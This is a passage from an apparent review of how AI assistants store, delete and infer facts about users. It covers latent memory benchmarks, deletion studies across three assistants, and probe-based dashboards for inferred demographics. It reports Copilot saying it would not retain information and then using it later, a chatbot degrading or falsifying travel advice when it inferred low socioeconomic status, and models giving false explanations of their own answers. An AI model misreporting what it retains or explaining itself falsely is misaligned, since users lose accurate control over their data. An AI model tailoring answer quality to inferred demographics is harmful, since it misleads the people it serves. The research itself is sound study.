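| Tracking changes in preferences | 73.4% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| Recalling reasons for changes | 81.8% | 64.9% | 80.8% |
| Making recommendations | 41.8% | 41.8% | 45.5% |
| Applying preferences to new situations | 59.6% | 46.9% | 54.4% |
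| All questions | 53.3% | 44.5% | 48.2% |

Latent memory scored higher than text retrieval overall, but not with the smallest language model, where it scored 30.1% against text retrieval's 31.9%. It also scored lower on LoCoMo, a test that asks for details from long conversations, with 33% against 51%. Das and colleagues acknowledge that latent memory is poor at storing facts and suggest combining it with a written store.

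The questions about changing preferences are relevant to correction, because someone who tells an assistant in March that they love running, and in June that they have given it up, has corrected the earlier statement. Text retrieval may find the March passage without the June one. LightMem, a system that keeps written memories, did even worse on these questions, at 35%. So even if a readable memory makes a correction easy to state, the assistant may keep using the older statement. However, the questions cover the whole course of a preference, so they don't directly measure how often the assistant uses the latest statement.

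Das and colleagues call their slots interpretable because slots from the same user form clusters, and because users whose conversations a language model judged unlike other users' also had slots further from those users' slots. This would help an engineer tell whose memory a slot holds, but not what that memory contains. Their main experiments don't include editing or deleting anything.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, use a smaller vector in a different place, the language model's weights. They train a set of weight adjustments that all users share, and each user's vector scales each adjustment up or down. Setting an entry to zero switches off one adjustment for that user. The entries resemble the knobs that Spišák and colleagues built for recommenders, but they have no labels.

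### What remains after deletion

If a user deletes a written memory, the fact may still be in an old conversation. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) examined the controls in three assistants and found that deleted information could survive in each.

| Assistant | What the user can delete | Where the fact survived |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Whole conversations, items in memory summaries | In the conversation, after a request to forget it |
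| Microsoft Copilot | Whole conversations, individual saved memories | In the conversation, after the user deleted the saved memory |
| Gemini | Whole conversations, individual prompts | In the assistant's later replies |

In the Copilot example, the assistant said it wouldn't retain the information, then referred to it in a later reply. These are single demonstrations, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. According to OpenAI's guidance, removing information may require deleting the chats in which the user shared or mentioned it. Deleting whole conversations and any summaries made from them would avoid the problem, but the user would lose everything else in them.

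A fact can shape later replies in a conversation even if no one repeats it. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a user mentions living in Paris, and later replies contain enough local detail to reveal the city. The eighth message still revealed the location when the model could see only the last five messages, because the fourth message was among those five and had drawn on the first.

Ohrimenko's remedy, DeLLM, records which earlier messages the language model received as input for each reply. Deleting a message then also deletes every reply that depended on it, directly or through other replies. If the model always receives the whole conversation, deleting the opening message removes every reply. DeLLM therefore gives the model only the messages most relevant to each question, so fewer replies depend on any one message. The user's later messages may also repeat the deleted fact, and the system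 has to search for matching content to find them.

This is the principle behind Kay's user models, which kept the evidence for each conclusion. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) supports it with tests of agents that store summaries and other records. The agents could often reproduce a secret code after its source had been deleted, sometimes by piecing it together from separate records. When the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary they could trace to the deleted source through their records, they could no longer recover the code in the settings they tested. They leave open what happens when the records are incomplete or the facts are in ordinary language, as is more likely in a real product.

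Even careful removal can leave traces. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, built a memory that tracks which stored values belong to each exchange and leaves them out on request. The assistant then disclosed fewer deleted answers than when Ramesh only told it to forget. But a statistical attack could distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained the exchange. The exchange may already have influenced other stored values. Such a trace may matter more to someone who has deleted a medical secret than to someone who only wants better recipes.

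All three studies test deletion. Correction is harder in one respect, because the assistant has to stop using the old fact and start using the new one. If the user changes "has diabetes" to "mother has diabetes", the old conversation can still be read either way.

### Reading and changing a hidden inference

A language model can also infer characteristics of a user that nobody has written down. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tried to display such inferences and let users change them. They worked with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, and studied its inferences about age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

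They first had language models generate thousands of conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender and other attributes. They added the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", to each conversation and recorded the chatbot's 5,120 internal values at that point. They then trained a probe, here a logistic regression that predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of those values. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

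To change an inference, the system adds a multiple of a probe's weights to the internal values while the chatbot writes its reply. Suppose there are only two values, currently (0.5, 1), and the probe for "male" has weights (1, −0.5). The weighted sum is 0, so the probability that the user is male is 50%. Adding twice the weights changes the values to (2.5, 0), and the probability rises to 92%. If a probe for "college-educated" has weights (0.4, 0.4), its probability also rises, from 65% to 73%, even though the edit was meant to change only the inferred gender. Chen and colleagues list their assumption that the attributes are independent as a limitation.

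For each attribute, the chatbot answered 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, with the attribute set to opposite values. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the kinds of user they were meant for in 93% to 100% of cases. These results came from a second set of probes, trained on the chatbot's internal activations at the end of the user's last message. The first set read the attributes slightly more accurately but changed the answers less reliably. The best direction for reading an inference is therefore not the best one for changing it, so a dashboard that uses one set to display attributes and the other to change them may not change exactly what it displays.

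Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, then used the dashboard while asking for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six exchanges, it was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all exchanges, it was right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). The dashboard showed that one man kept getting suggestions for dresses because the assistant had classified him as female. A display can therefore be wrong about the person but still show correctly what is driving the replies, and a correction is most useful in that case.

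The controls also exposed behaviour that users would want to know about even if the inference were correct. When one participant set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened a ten-day trip to eight days. In the researchers' tests, the same change led it to say that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, after suggesting some earlier. Three participants got more detailed answers by setting their gender to male. A woman who does this gets a better reply by making the user model less accurate, so the fix she needs is to change how the chatbot uses gender.

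### Inferences nobody thought to probe

High accuracy doesn't prove that a probe has found something the model uses. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tests four well-known claims by comparing probes with what one could predict from the input alone. One of the claims is that language models represent their users' demographics. The input text largely explained some of the four, while others held up. Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures are open to the same doubt because they instructed language models to make each conversation reflect the imaginary user's attribute. However, accuracy generally rose in the network's deeper layers, which they take as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the wording.

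Garg's method divides a probe's gain over a simple predictor by the largest gain possible. If a predictor using only the wording is 94% accurate and perfect information would give 100%, a probe with 97% accuracy achieves half the possible gain. If the predictor is only 70% accurate, the same probe achieves 90% of it. A small gain would weaken the accuracy figures as evidence of a user model inside the chatbot. It wouldn't weaken the finding that changing the internal values changes the replies, but that finding doesn't prove that the chatbot was already using the attribute, because a large enough change could introduce a stereotype that hadn't affected the replies before.

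More recent work covers more user attributes. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a compact vector that lets a second copy of the model, which hasn't seen the conversation, reproduce the first copy's inferences about the user. The researchers can read this vector with probes and write to it. They cover 13 attributes, including how much the user trusts AI and whether the user is seeking the truth. But they had to choose those attributes in advance, much as Rich had to choose Grundy's vocabulary.

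A dashboard therefore lets users correct only the inferences its designers thought to include. The user with the diabetic mother could set age, gender, education and status correctly and still get advice for diabetics. A developer could add a probe for diabetes, but not for every mistaken assumption a model might make about someone.

Such controls may also become less reliable as a conversation goes on. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that the directions for concepts such as factuality can shift, and that the same intervention can have very different effects at different points. The study didn't cover user attributes, but developers would need to test a dashboard late in long conversations as well as at the start.

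Users who notice a wrong assumption can always correct it by stating the truth, for example that they are asking on their mother's behalf. Asking the assistant what it has assumed might reveal some assumptions, though Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models gave convincing but false explanations of their own answers.
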